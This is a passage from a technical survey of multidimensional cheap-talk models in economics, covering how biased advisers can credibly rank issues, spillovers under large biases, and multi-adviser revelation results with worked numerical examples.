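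For those comparisons, she can make it easier for the favourite to win. She might say whether twice the first fact is at least as large as the second, instead of whether the first is larger. The decision-maker then learns little if the favourite wins, but a lot if the other issue does. She need only say which issue is better, because a decision-maker who knows her bias will make the adjustment himself.

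Suppose the adviser's bias is 0.1 higher on the first issue than on the second, with equal weights and the same independent facts as before. If the decision-maker believed a plain ranking, she would rank the first issue higher even when its fact was lower by up to 0.1. When he allows for this, his actions change, and she favours the first issue over a wider range. In equilibrium, she says whether the second fact exceeds the first by more than 0.255. If it does, he sets the action at 0.25 on the first issue and 0.75 on the second. Otherwise, he sets them at 0.60 and 0.40. His loss per issue is 0.059, only slightly above the 0.056 with equal biases. Only the difference between the biases matters, so biases of 5.1 and 5 give the same result as 0.2 and 0.1. Equilibria of this form exist for any difference below 1/2.

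Larger differences require her to change the slope of the comparison as well. In an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, her biases are 1 and 1/4, and she says whether the second fact is above 0.16 plus 0.11 times the first. If it is, the actions are 0.49 and 0.61, and if not, they are 0.54 and 0.11. Her losses grow with the square of the distance from her ideal, and she is much further from it on the first issue, so a fall of 0.05 there hurts her about as much as a rise of 0.50 on the second helps her. The decision-maker learns almost nothing about the first issue, but his loss on the second falls by about half, to 0.042. With a bias of 1/4, she could not have given useful advice on the second issue alone, but she can when it is combined with an issue on which she is even more biased.

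As the biases grow, the weights must be closer to equal for a comparison to be credible. If both biases are 1/2, a credible comparison exists as long as the larger weight is less than three times the smaller. If both are 1, the larger weight must be less than 5/3 times the smaller. Levy and Razin hold the asymmetry fixed and let the conflict grow, and they reach more pessimistic conclusions.

Advisers who care only about the resulting prices can remain credible when their stakes in the issues are much more unequal. Suppose a salesperson's commission on the first product is ten times her commission on the second. In the simple equilibrium that Chakraborty and Harbaugh construct, praising the second product raises the buyer's estimate of it from 0.25 to 0.75 and lowers his estimate of the first from 0.52 to 0.48. The two effects on her income cancel, so she has no reason to lie. The buyer still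 learns a good deal about the product on which she earns less, however unequal the commissions are.

The third, more general theorem shows that, with two issues, credible comparisons remain possible under any sufficiently small departure from symmetry in preferences or in the distribution of the facts, except in rare borderline cases. The size of the departure allowed depends on the case. The proof treats the equilibrium as the solution to a set of equations, and that solution normally shifts only slightly when the preferences or the distribution change slightly.

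Their fourth theorem doesn't require the issues to be similar, but it does require more of them. Suppose all the biases are 1 and the largest weight is at most ten times the smallest. If no two issues had weights close enough to compare, then each weight, in descending order, would be at most 3/5 of the one before. The sixth would be at most (3/5)⁵, or about 0.08, times the first, which is less than the one tenth required. So the adviser can credibly compare at least two of any six issues. The general proof also allows biases, the decision-maker's preferences and distributions to differ across issues. It divides the range of possible issues into finitely many groups whose members are similar enough to compare, so once there are more issues than groups, two issues must be in the same group.

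The facts must be independent, so that comparing two issues doesn't alter beliefs about the rest. Chakraborty and Harbaugh conclude that a liberal and a conservative who disagree about everything can still tell each other something useful if they have enough issues to discuss. The theorem guarantees only one credible comparison at first, but the number of credible comparisons grows with the number of issues. It also requires the range of biases and weights to stay fixed as issues are added. If each new issue matters much less to the adviser than the one before, there may be no pair she can credibly compare.

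## How bias on one issue spoils advice on another, 2004 to 2007

The ranking results suggest that a decision-maker can nearly always get something useful from a biased adviser by asking about more issues. Levy and Razin disagreed. With two issues, the decision-maker and the adviser always agree on some combination of them. But her report on that combination can also change his beliefs about the combination on which they disagree, and if her bias is large, she will choose her report mainly for that effect. In their 2004 working paper, Levy and Razin concluded that extra issues cannot improve communication when interests are too far apart. That conclusion is too strong, and they claimed less in the version published in 2007.

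### Misreporting an issue on which she has no bias

Suppose the two facts are normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is *r*. The adviser weights both issues equally. She wants the first action higher by *B* and has no bias on the second. Without advice, the decision-maker sets both actions at 0, and his expected loss is 2.

If *r* = 0, she can report the second fact exactly. He sets the second action equal to it and leaves the first at 0, so her report cannot affect the action she is biased about. His loss falls to 1, however large *B* is. Sarıtaş, Yüksel and Gezici (2015), in *Quadratic Multi-Dimensional Signaling Games and Affine Equilibria*, give a similar example with uniformly distributed facts and a bias of 0.3 on the first issue.

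If the facts are correlated, the second is evidence about the first, and his best estimate of θ₁ given θ₂ is *r*θ₂. So if he takes a report *m* at face value, he sets the second action at *m* and the first at *rm*. Her loss is

(*rm* − θ₁ − *B*)² + (*m* − θ₂)²,

which is smallest when

*m* = (θ₂ + *r*(θ₁ + *B*)) / (1 + *r*²).

With *r* = 0.5 and *B* = 10, she overstates the second fact by 4 when the first fact is at its predicted level, *r*θ₂. If both facts are 0, for example, she reports 4 and the actions become 2 and 4. She dislikes the error on the second issue, but her total loss falls from 100 to 80 because the first action is closer to the 10 she wants.

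He can't fix this by subtracting 4 from her report, because she would then add another 4. However he decodes her messages, he will choose a pair of actions on the line *a*₁ = *ra*₂, and she will pick the message that leads to the point on that line nearest her ideal.

He might instead ask for only the part of the second fact that is unrelated to the first, θ₂ − *r*θ₁. This tells him nothing about θ₁, so the first action stays at 0 and he sets the second equal to her report. But now her report moves only the second action, which she wants to equal θ₂. If the facts are 2 and 1, the honest answer is 0, but she prefers to send 1. Once he realises that she is sending θ₂, he uses it to estimate θ₁ as well, and she has a reason to exaggerate again. (A binding promise to leave the first action alone would solve the problem, but he cannot make one in a cheap-talk model.)

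Other weighted sums fail too. If she reports *v*₁θ₁ + *v*₂θ₂, his two actions move in the proportions *v*₁ + *rv*₂ to *rv*₁ + *v*₂. She wants to report how far her ideal lies in that direction, which matches the weighted sum he asked for only if *v*₁ and *v*₂ are equal or opposite, leaving only the sum and the difference of the facts. Her bias is *B* on both the sum and the difference, so she would not report either exactly.

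She can still give a coarse report on the sum. When the facts are normally distributed with equal variances, their sum and difference are independent, so she can treat the sum as a single issue and say only whether it is "low" or "high". Because she is biased upwards, "low" has to mean very low. The table shows this two-message equilibrium for *r* = 0.5.

| Bias on the first issue | How often she says "low" | His expected loss | His loss if the facts were uncorrelated |
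|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 1.57 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 1.94 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.01% | 2.00 | 1 |
| 10 | less than once in 10³⁰ | 2.00 | 1 |

The equilibrium is influential at every bias, because hearing "low" would change the decision maker's actions. But at a bias of 3 the adviser almost never says "low", so he loses nearly all the benefit of her lack of bias on the second issue.

### The argument for any two issues

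Levy and Razin consider biases *b*₁ and *b*₂ that grow in fixed proportion, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. Take two pairs of actions that her messages can bring about, and let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the differences between them on each issue. With squared losses, the biases affect her choice between the pairs only through the term

*w*₁*b*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂*d*₂.

If the biases are very large and this term isn't close to zero, it outweighs everything else. She then prefers the same pair whatever the facts are, and the other message is never sent. So the actions must lie almost exactly along a line with slope

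−*w*₁*b*₁ / (*w*₂*b*₂).

This is the direction of agreement. When she compares two points on it, her preference depends on the state only through θ₁ − (*b*₁/*b*₂)θ₂. That quantity is constant along any line with slope *b*₂/*b*₁, which is the direction of conflict. Her messages therefore divide the possible states into strips parallel to the direction of conflict, and she can tell him only which strip the state is in.

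Levy and Razin compare such an adviser to someone with lexicographic preferences. She ranks options first by how far they move the actions in the direction of conflict, and considers the direction of agreement only to break ties.

They then place two requirements on the strips:

- **No spillover.** The average state must be equally far along the direction of conflict in every strip. Otherwise she would always name the strip that gives her the most.
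- **Equal spacing.** The boundary between two neighbouring strips must be halfway between the actions they lead to, as in the single-issue model with no bias.

Either requirement can often be met alone, but Levy and Razin argue that a partition almost never meets both. Equal spacing depends only on how likely the state is to be at each point along the direction of agreement. The no-spillover requirement also depends on what each of those points implies about the direction of conflict. A small change in the correlation between the two directions can therefore move the boundaries that avoid spillovers without moving the equally spaced ones, so that a partition that met both requirements before the change no longer does.

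In some cases the no-spillover requirement alone rules out influence. This happens when the state's expected position along the direction of conflict, graphed against its position along the direction of agreement, crosses its average only once. Any division into strips then creates a spillover. If the curve is below average to the left of the crossing and above average to the right, the leftmost strip must average too low. Either the strip ends before the crossing and lies entirely below average, or everything outside it is above average, so the strip itself must average below.

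This happens with the correlated facts. The direction of agreement is the second issue and the direction of conflict is the first, so the curve is *r*θ₂. It crosses its average of 0 once unless *r* = 0, in which case it is flat and every division works. Levy and Razin find a single crossing in two further cases, both with an adviser who gives the issues unequal weights. In the first, the facts are independent and uniform, and the biases are equal. In the second, the state is equally likely to be anywhere in a disc. The disc case shows that a spillover can come from the shape of the set of possible states, even when the facts are uncorrelated.

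### What the published version gave up

The equal-spacing requirement is too strict. It assumes that an adviser is indifferent between two pairs of actions when the state is midway between them, which is true only if the line joining the pairs runs exactly along the direction of agreement. The line may be tilted slightly, and when the bias is large, even a small tilt noticeably shifts the boundary at which the adviser is indifferent.

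Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2021), in *Signaling Games in Multiple Dimensions*, give an exact limit on the tilt for an adviser with equal weights. If the state equals the average for some message, she must be willing to send that message. Her loss from doing so is the squared length of her bias, *b*₁² + *b*₂², and it must be no greater than her loss from sending any other. This gives

2|*b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂| ≤ *d*₁² + *d*₂².

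The left side therefore has to be small when the biases are large, but it need not be zero.

A numerical example shows that this matters. Suppose both facts are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the weights are equal, and the biases are 400 and 100. The adviser says whether the second fact is above or below 0.096 plus 0.250 times the first. If it is above, the decision-maker sets the actions at 0.47 and 0.61. If it is below, he sets them at 0.59 and 0.12. Moving from the first pair to the second raises the first action by 0.121 and lowers the second by 0.485. The two effects on her loss almost cancel, and the small remainder puts her point of indifference exactly on the dividing line. (The line's slope is 0.2497 before rounding, and at such a large bias the third and fourth decimals matter.)

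She says "below" in 22% of states, and his loss on the second issue falls from 0.083 to 0.043. That is almost as low as the 0.042 in Chakraborty and Harbaugh's example with biases of 1 and 1/4, although these biases are 400 times as large. The same construction works for any larger biases in the ratio 4 to 1, and small changes in the weights or the distribution move the dividing line only slightly. According to the 2004 theorem, this equilibrium should not exist once the biases are large enough. Kazıklı and colleagues also report a 2019 proof by Sémirat that, with uniform facts and only two messages, an informative equilibrium exists for every bias vector.

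In the published comment, *On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Levy and Razin (2007) say only that spillovers impose "bounds on communication". They work mainly with lexicographic preferences and put a limit on the number of different actions that advice can produce. In a separate appendix, *Supplement to “On the Limits of Communication in Multidimensional Cheap Talk”* (2007), they extend the limit to advisers with more ordinary preferences and large biases. If the curve crosses its average *k* times, *k* actions account for nearly all the probability in any equilibrium. The proof uses the no-spillover requirement and drops equal spacing.

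For the square with biases in the ratio 4 to 1, the curve crosses three times, so there can be at most three actions, which is consistent with the two in the example. With a single crossing, the decision-maker almost always takes the same action. If the facts have no upper or lower limit, he may still take others on rare occasions, as in the table above, where "low" remained possible but became extremely unlikely.

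So the strong negative conclusion holds when there is a single crossing. With more crossings, large biases make advice coarse but not necessarily useless.

### How this fits with the rankings

Chakraborty and Harbaugh found that an adviser with any given bias can credibly rank two issues if the issues are similar enough, while Levy and Razin found cases in which a large enough bias ruins advice. These results are compatible because the first fixes the bias and requires the asymmetry between the issues to be small, while the second fixes the asymmetry and lets the bias grow.

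Independent uniform facts with equal biases and unequal weights show how the two results meet. Chakraborty and Harbaugh's limits on the ratio of the larger weight to the smaller, 3 at a bias of 1/2 and 5/3 at a bias of 1, both fit the formula

(4*b* + 1) / (4*b* − 1).

To derive the formula, suppose the first issue has the larger weight. The adviser is then reluctant to say that the second is better. At the limit, she says so only in the most extreme state, where the first fact is 0 and the second is 1. The decision-maker would respond to that message with actions of 0 and 1, and to the other message with 1/2 and 1/2. In that state she is indifferent between the two messages if *w*₁(*b* − 1/4) = *w*₂(*b* + 1/4), which gives the formula.

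| Bias on each issue | The larger weight must be less than this many times the smaller |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 100 | 1.005 |

By the ranking theorem, comparisons work at every bias in the table if the weights are close enough to equal. But for any given inequality between the weights, they fail once the bias is large enough. If she cares 10% more about the first issue, for example, they fail once the bias reaches 5.25.

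This makes the symmetric case a risky guide to very biased advisers. Levy and Razin warn that equal biases and equal weights are attractive in applied work because they are simple, but that other values can give completely different results. A decision-maker who knows only that an adviser's bias is around 100 would need to know her relative weights to within half a per cent before he could rely on her ranking, whereas at a bias of 1 he would need only a rough idea of them.

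Levy and Razin do accept that combining issues can help when the conflict is moderate. With biases of 0.4 and 0.3, both too large for separate advice on uniform facts, they find a two-message equilibrium that survives small changes to the model. (The dividing line they print roughly fits the two biases swapped round.)

A salesperson who cares only about commissions can stay credible even when one commission is ten times the other, while an adviser with squared losses and a very large bias may not. The salesperson is completely indifferent between two messages that earn her the same, so the decision-maker can attach them to whatever facts make them credible. The adviser still cares slightly about accuracy, however biased she is, so she uses the facts to choose between two messages that serve her bias equally well. Her choice determines the direction of the strips, and those strips may produce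 a spillover.

### Exact reports from one adviser

For some biases and distributions, one adviser can report a weighted sum of the facts exactly. Kazıklı and colleagues call this a linear equilibrium. They worked out when it is possible for two independent facts with the same distribution and an adviser who weights the issues equally.

If she is biased on both issues, the only candidate is *b*₁θ₂ − *b*₂θ₁, which measures the state at right angles to her bias. The decision-maker's expectation of *b*₁θ₁ + *b*₂θ₂, the state measured along her bias, must then be the same after every report.

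| Biases | What she reports | When it is credible |
|---|---|---|
| Zero on one issue | The fact on that issue | Always |
| Equal | The difference between the facts | Only if the distribution is symmetric around its mean |
| Equal in size but opposite | The sum of the facts | Always |
| Unequal in size, neither zero | *b*₁θ₂ − *b*₂θ₁ | Only if the facts are normally distributed |

An adviser with opposite biases on the two issues wants to raise one action and lower the other. Swapping the two facts reverses their difference but leaves their sum unchanged, and both orders are equally likely. The sum therefore gives no information about which fact is higher.

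With equal biases, a similar argument requires the distribution of the facts to be symmetric. Replacing each fact with the mirror image of the other around the mean leaves their difference unchanged but turns a high sum into an equally low one. Under symmetry the two cases are equally likely, so the expected sum is the same for every difference.

That argument fails when the biases are unequal. Suppose the biases are 2 and 1, and the facts θ₁ and θ₂ are uniform between 0 and 1. She would report 2θ₂ − θ₁. The lowest possible report, −1, reveals that θ₁ is 1 and θ₂ is 0, so 2θ₁ + θ₂ is 2. The highest, 2, reveals that θ₁ is 0 and θ₂ is 1, so 2θ₁ + θ₂ is only 1. She will understate, because her bias favors a higher value of 2θ₁ + θ₂ and a low report implies one. This problem disappears if the facts are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, because 2θ₂ − θ₁ and 2θ₁ + θ₂ are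 then independent. Kazıklı and colleagues show that with any number of such facts, she can reveal everything except the state's position along her bias, however large that bias is.

These conditions apply only to exact linear reports. Rougher comparisons, like the one with biases of 1 and 1/4, can be credible without them.

For correlated normal facts, Kazıklı and colleagues give a sufficient condition:

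*b*₁*b*₂(σ₂² − σ₁²) + (*b*₁² − *b*₂²)ρ = 0,

where σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances and ρ is the covariance. With equal variances, it holds if the facts are uncorrelated or if the biases are equal in size.

In the example with a correlation of 0.5, an adviser can therefore become more useful by becoming more biased. If she has a bias of 10 on the first issue only, her advice is practically worthless, and the decision-maker's loss stays at about 2. If she also has a bias of 10 on the second issue, she can report the difference between the facts exactly, and his loss falls to 1.5. If her bias on the second issue is −10 instead, she can report the sum, and his loss falls to 0.5.

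The sum and the difference are the best and worst single weighted sums he could hear in this example, judged by his expected loss. *Simple Communication* (Bizzotto and Hancart, 2025) finds the same more generally for messages that take the form of a score. When the facts are normally distributed, the linear scores possible in equilibrium are the best and the worst, judged before anyone knows the facts. Which of the two this adviser can report honestly depends on whether her biases have opposite signs or the same sign.

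## Two advisers who make mistakes or face limited options, 2004 to 2019

In Battaglini's construction, one adviser's exact report fixes the actions along one direction, so the other adviser's report cannot spill over into it. This relies on the facts and actions having no upper or lower limits and on neither adviser ever making a mistake. The two reports can contradict each other if there are limits, and spillovers return if advisers make mistakes.

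### Reports that contradict each other

In the budget example, the policymaker takes the education figure from the right-wing analyst and the military figure from the left-wing one. Suppose the best budget is 40% for education, 40% for the military and 20% for healthcare. If the right-wing analyst reports 70% for education, the two figures add up to 110%, which is impossible because healthcare spending cannot be negative. The policymaker can tell that someone has lied, but not who, and still has to choose a budget.

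As with contradictory reports on a single issue, the policymaker can punish both analysts by adopting a belief that leads to spending everything on healthcare. This leaves nothing for education or the military, so neither analyst gains by provoking it, however biased she is.

Ambrus and Takahashi give a general condition for when such a punishment exists. They let each adviser report the whole state, which loses nothing, because any fully revealing equilibrium can be rewritten in this form. Suppose adviser 1 reports θ and adviser 2 reports θ′. Either the state is θ′ and adviser 1 lied, or it is θ and adviser 2 lied. The decision-maker needs one action that deters both lies:

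- In state θ′, adviser 1 must not prefer it to θ′.
- In state θ, adviser 2 must not prefer it to θ.

With two equally weighted issues and squared losses, the actions that adviser 1 prefers to θ′ fill a disc around her ideal point, with θ′ on its edge. Likewise, the actions that adviser 2 prefers to θ fill a disc around adviser 2's ideal point, with θ on its edge. A fully revealing equilibrium exists if and only if, for every pair of states θ and θ′, some feasible action lies outside both discs. The condition does not depend on the states' probabilities.

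If the range of states has no limits, two discs can never cover it, so full revelation is always possible. Full revelation is also possible if the lengths of the two biases sum to at most half the greatest distance between two states, which matches Battaglini's limit for opposite biases on a single issue. Increasing either bias never makes full revelation easier.

### A square where full revelation fails

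Suppose both facts lie between 0 and 1, so the possible states form a square. Adviser 1 has bias (1, 1). Adviser 2 has bias (−0.1, 0), so she nearly agrees with the decision-maker. These biases are not parallel, so the original construction would reveal both facts if they could take any value.

In state (0, 0), adviser 1's ideal is the opposite corner, (1, 1). The point in the square farthest from that ideal is (0, 0), so she would prefer any other action. To keep her honest in that state, the decision-maker must choose (0, 0) whenever adviser 2 reports it, whatever adviser 1 tells him.

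Adviser 2 can exploit this. In state (0.05, 0) her ideal is (−0.05, 0), and her loss is 0.01 if she is honest. If she reports (0, 0), the decision maker has to choose (0, 0), and her loss falls to 0.0025. So she lies, and full revelation is impossible.

The same argument applies whenever adviser 1's bias is above 1/2 on both issues and adviser 2 wants at least one action even slightly lower. Ambrus and Takahashi prove that when full revelation fails, there are two regions of states and a minimum error such that, in every equilibrium, the action differs from the true state by at least that minimum throughout one of the regions.

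If adviser 2's bias were (1, 0) instead, the corner (0, 0) would be the worst outcome for both advisers. The decision-maker could choose it whenever their reports contradicted each other, so full revelation would be possible however large the biases were.

When biases are very large, full revelation depends on whether some possible state is the worst for both advisers. Each corner of a square is the worst point for a quarter of all bias directions, so many pairs of advisers share a worst corner. On a disc, each point on the edge is the worst for only one direction. If the disc has radius 1, full revelation fails whenever the advisers' biases point in different directions and either bias is longer than 1.

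Ambrus and Takahashi conclude that limits on what the facts can be matter more than the number of issues. Whether there is one bounded issue or several, two advisers can be relied on to reveal everything at any size of bias only if they share a worst outcome, which is less likely with several issues. This removes much of the contrast Battaglini drew between one issue and several. Further rounds of talk can help, because a lie may then lead to a random action, which advisers with squared losses dislike. But if the biases are large enough, extra rounds make no difference.

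### Small disagreements

Even where full revelation is possible, it may require a drastic response to a trivial disagreement. If the square stays the same but adviser 1's bias shrinks to (0.1, 0.1), with adviser 2's still at (−0.1, 0), the biases are now small enough for a fully revealing equilibrium to exist.

Suppose adviser 1 reports (0.001, 0) and adviser 2 reports (0, 0). The decision-maker cannot choose (0, 0), because adviser 2 would then lie in state (0.001, 0). He cannot choose anything else near that corner either, because adviser 1 would then lie in state (0, 0). The nearest actions that deter both advisers from lying are (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2). Two honest advisers could send these conflicting reports if they rounded their figures differently.

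Ambrus and Takahashi therefore add a requirement called diagonal continuity. As the two advisers' observations approach the same state, the action must approach the right one for that state. Battaglini's construction meets this requirement when the range of possible states is unbounded. But in a disc, or any other bounded two-dimensional range with a smooth edge, a fully revealing equilibrium can meet it only if the biases point in the same direction, even if the biases are small. In the square, no fully revealing equilibrium meets it if one adviser wants both actions higher and the other wants at least one lower.

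Partial advice does better. Unless their biases are exactly opposite, both advisers want to push the actions in some common direction. The decision-maker can sort some of the states into groups by how far he would move in that direction, ask both advisers which group the state is in, and act on the answer that implies the smaller move. If only one adviser exaggerates, the action does not change, and an adviser who understates hurts herself. Under mild conditions, this beats having no advice, satisfies diagonal continuity and still works however large the biases grow, whereas a single adviser cannot always offer as much.

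Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, reach a more favourable result for a decision-maker who is unsure of both the direction and the size of the advisers' biases. He knows only that each adviser's bias lies in a certain cone, a set that limits its direction but not its size. They prove that whenever a fully revealing equilibrium exists, there is also one in which small deviations bring only small punishments. They give a necessary and sufficient condition for such an equilibrium, which relates the cones to the edge of the set of feasible policies. They also construct a "min rule" for the decision-maker that supports such an equilibrium whenever one exists.

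This is consistent with the example with small biases. Cones allow for arbitrarily large biases, and with those the square example has no fully revealing equilibrium, robust or not.

A mild response can be enough. Suppose the decision-maker knows only that neither adviser wants either action lower. He can then believe the lower of their two figures on each issue, as he could on a single issue with two advisers who are both biased upwards. A slight understatement moves the action only slightly, and he doesn't need to know how biased they are.

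The rule is as fragile as it was on a single issue. For example, if the advisers know that their figures may be slightly off, the lower figure tends to be too low, and an adviser can raise the action by overstating hers so that the other adviser's figure sets it. Diagonal continuity limits the damage from small errors that nobody expects, but advisers who expect errors may stop being honest.

### How mistakes bring spillovers back

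Levy and Razin observed that Battaglini's result depends on both advisers having identical information. The example of correlated facts from the previous section, again with *r* = 0.5, shows why. Adviser 1, the adviser from that example, has a bias of *B* on the first issue only, and adviser 2 is biased only on the second. The decision-maker therefore asks adviser 1 about the second fact and adviser 2 about the first.

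If adviser 2 knows the first fact exactly, her report settles the first action and adviser 1 has no influence over it. But suppose adviser 2's report contains an independent error with variance σ². The second fact is evidence about the first, so the decision-maker now uses both reports to estimate the first fact. If adviser 1 raises her report by one unit, the first action rises by

κ = *r*σ² / (1 − *r*² + σ²).

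If he takes the reports at face value, she will overstate the second fact by κ*B*/(1 + κ²) on average.

| Typical error in adviser 2's report (σ) | Effect on the first action of each unit in adviser 1's report | Overstatement if *B* = 10 | Overstatement if *B* = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.07 | 6.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.2 | 123 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 2.6 | 264 |
| No adviser 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 400 |

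The size of the bias therefore matters again. When the other report has a typical error of 0.1, an adviser with a bias of 1000 overstates the fact by more than six of its standard deviations. As with a lone adviser, subtracting the expected overstatement doesn't help.

If the facts were uncorrelated, these two advisers would stay honest despite the errors, because neither report would be evidence about the other's question. This depends partly on their particular biases. With biases of (1, 0) and (1, 1) instead, the two questions the decision maker has to ask share a fact, so the answers are correlated even when the facts are independent.

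In their working paper, Levy and Razin conjectured that their negative result for very biased advisers extends to several imperfectly informed advisers. They reasoned that each adviser sees the others' reports as private information that the decision-maker already has, so each message she sends leads to a lottery over actions. But they had extended only one step of the proof, in a special case. The theorem they hoped to extend was also too strong.

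Battaglini showed in *Policy Advice with Imperfectly Informed Experts* (2004) that a decision-maker can still extract information on several issues from many experts who each see the facts with error. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, point out that this result needs a specific kind of continuous noise, facts whose values have no limits, and a "diffuse" prior, which treats all values across an infinite range as equally likely beforehand. The result does not extend to proper priors, whose probabilities add up to 1.

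The example above suggests why a diffuse prior helps. If each fact has variance *V* instead of 1, κ becomes *r*σ²/((1 − *r*²)*V* + σ²), which shrinks towards zero as *V* grows. A decision-maker who knows almost nothing beforehand relies almost entirely on adviser 2 for the first fact. Some spillover remains for any finite *V*, and it matters if the bias is large enough.

### Splitting the answer between two advisers

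Ambrus and Lu aim only to come close to full revelation. Their method works even when the advice concerns a single issue. Battaglini had found that, in this case, rare mistakes rule out an equilibrium in which both advisers report exactly what they see.

A scale from 0 to 100 has 10 blocks, each with 10 cells of length 1. Adviser 1 reports the position, from 1 to 10, of the state's cell within its block. Adviser 2 adds the block number to that position, subtracts 1, subtracts another 10 if the total is above 10, and reports the result. A state of 37.4 is in the eighth cell of the fourth block, so adviser 1 reports 8 and adviser 2 reports 1. Only one cell fits both reports, and the decision-maker chooses its midpoint, 37.5.

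Neither answer is much use alone, and a lie by either adviser moves the action by at least 9. An adviser who wants the action 4 higher or 4 lower therefore prefers to be honest. Ordinary tens and units digits would not work, because the adviser who reported the units could shift the action by 1. If all states are equally likely, the decision-maker's expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.08. If he consulted just one adviser with a bias of 4, it would be about 132, and if he let her decide, it would be 16.

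Every pair of answers fits some cell, so the advisers cannot contradict each other. The method therefore suits what Ambrus and Lu call replacement noise, where each adviser nearly always sees the exact state but occasionally sees an unrelated value. If advisers strictly prefer to be honest when there are no such mistakes, they still do when the chance of a mistake is small enough. If the range of possible states is large enough relative to the biases, the cells can be as narrow as the decision-maker likes. The method extends to several issues, with each adviser giving one such answer per issue, but it doesn't work when the advisers' biases are too large relative to the range.

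It breaks down under continuous noise, where the advisers make small errors all the time. Suppose the state is 38, adviser 1 sees 37.99 and adviser 2 sees 38.01. Adviser 1 reports 8, but adviser 2 sees the ninth cell and reports 2. Together these reports indicate the eighth cell of the fifth block, so the action is 47.5. An adviser near the edge of a cell will try to guess what the other has seen and adjust her report. The other then has a reason to adjust too, and these adjustments can undo the whole arrangement.

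Ambrus and Lu offer two remedies. If the range has no limits, the advisers can report privately to a neutral mediator, who passes their reports on if they are compatible. If they are not, the mediator makes up a pair of reports, drawn from a distribution so wide that the advisers' expected losses are infinite. Any lie risks that outcome, so both advisers tell the truth, even if their errors are large. The result requires a decision-maker who is able and willing to take actions without limit, which few real decisions allow.

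The other remedy needs no mediator and also works on large bounded ranges, but it requires stricter assumptions about the noise. In the first round, adviser 1 announces cell boundaries that put everything adviser 2 might have observed in one cell. In the second round, both advisers identify the cell, and the decision-maker learns exactly what adviser 1 observed.

It remained an open question how much advisers whose signals contain continuous noise can reveal in a single round without a mediator. Ambrus and Lu present their schemes mainly as recommendations for a decision-maker who can design the consultation, because the answers advisers must give do not correspond to any natural issue.

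### Ignoring the second adviser

All the positive results here concern what can happen in some equilibrium. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, point out that with cheap talk, the decision-maker can always ignore one of two advisers, who then sends uninformative messages. Any equilibrium outcome with one adviser is therefore still possible with two. Their model has a single issue and two actions, but this argument applies to any number of issues or actions.

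Suppose an investor gains θ by buying an asset, where θ is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. One analyst wants him to buy whenever θ is above −0.5, the other only when it is above 0.3. If he listens to the first and ignores the second, he buys whenever the first recommends it, and his expected gain is 0.19. If he buys only when both recommend it, his expected gain is 0.23, compared with 0.25 if he knew θ. Both outcomes are equilibria. (He would also get 0.23 by listening to the second analyst alone.)

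The argument fails if lying itself lowers an adviser's payoff. An adviser whom nobody heeds then does better by telling the truth, which gives the decision-maker a reason to listen to her. Even so, Sanesi and Vaccari find that two advisers with opposite biases do not outperform every equilibrium with one, because a sufficiently sceptical decision-maker can get almost full information from a single adviser when lying lowers her payoff in this way.

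## Advisers whose motives are known and do not depend on the facts, 2010 to 2021

A decision-maker who cannot count on a second adviser must rely on what one adviser will tell him. In Levy and Razin's worst cases, the adviser is very biased but still cares a little about the facts. An adviser who doesn't care about the facts at all can be more useful, as long as the decision-maker knows what that adviser wants.

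In *Persuasion by Cheap Talk*, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) study advisers with state-independent preferences, meaning that what they want the decision-maker to do does not depend on the facts. A salesperson on commission, for example, wants the sale whether or not the product is good. If an adviser always wants a higher action, nothing she says about a single issue is credible. But if she knows about two or more issues, she can always say something credible that changes the decision-maker's estimates.

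The result holds even when the issues differ and the adviser cares far more about one than another, so it covers cases where a simple ranking fails. But it assumes that the decision-maker knows the adviser's preferences exactly, and this assumption later drew the main objection.

### Turning the dividing line

In their opening example, a news network knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is independent of the other's and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The audience's estimates are *a*₁ and *a*₂. The network gains viewers when people think a scandal is serious, and for partisan reasons it gains more from the first. Its payoff is 4*a*₁ + *a*₂. If it says nothing, both estimates are 1/2 and its payoff is 2.5.

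Suppose the network says only which scandal is worse. If it names the first, the audience's estimates are 2/3 and 1/3, which are worth 3 to the network. If it names the second, the estimates are 1/3 and 2/3, which are worth only 2. The network would therefore always name the first, and the audience would ignore what it said.

On a graph with θ₁ across and θ₂ up, the ranking divides the square of possible facts along its diagonal. The network plays up the second scandal if the facts lie above the line and the first if they lie below it. Now turn the line around the centre of the square so that it becomes flatter. With a slope of *s* between 0 and 1, playing up the second scandal leads to estimates of

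*a*₁ = 1/2 − *s*/6 and *a*₂ = 3/4 − *s*²/12,

and playing up the first leads to 1/2 + *s*/6 and 1/4 + *s*²/12.

| Slope of the line | Estimates if it plays up the second scandal | Payoff | Estimates if it plays up the first | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.67 | 2.00 | 0.67, 0.33 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.42, 0.73 | 2.40 | 0.58, 0.27 | 2.60 |
| 0.36 | 0.44, 0.74 | 2.50 | 0.56, 0.26 | 2.50 |
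| 0 | 0.50, 0.75 | 2.75 | 0.50, 0.25 | 2.25 |

The network values the two messages equally, and so has no reason to lie, when *s*² + 8*s* − 3 = 0, which gives a slope of √19 − 4, or about 0.36. Playing up the scandal it favours raises the audience's estimate of that scandal only from 0.50 to 0.56, whereas playing up the other raises the estimate of that one from 0.50 to 0.74. The audience's expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.080 on the favoured scandal and from 0.083 to 0.026 on the other.

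If the network gave the first scandal *r* times the weight of the second, with *r* at least 1, the slope would be √(*r*² + 3) − *r*. With equal weights the slope is 1, and the network simply ranks the two scandals. When *r* is 100 the slope is 0.015, so the network in effect reports only whether the second scandal is more or less serious than average.

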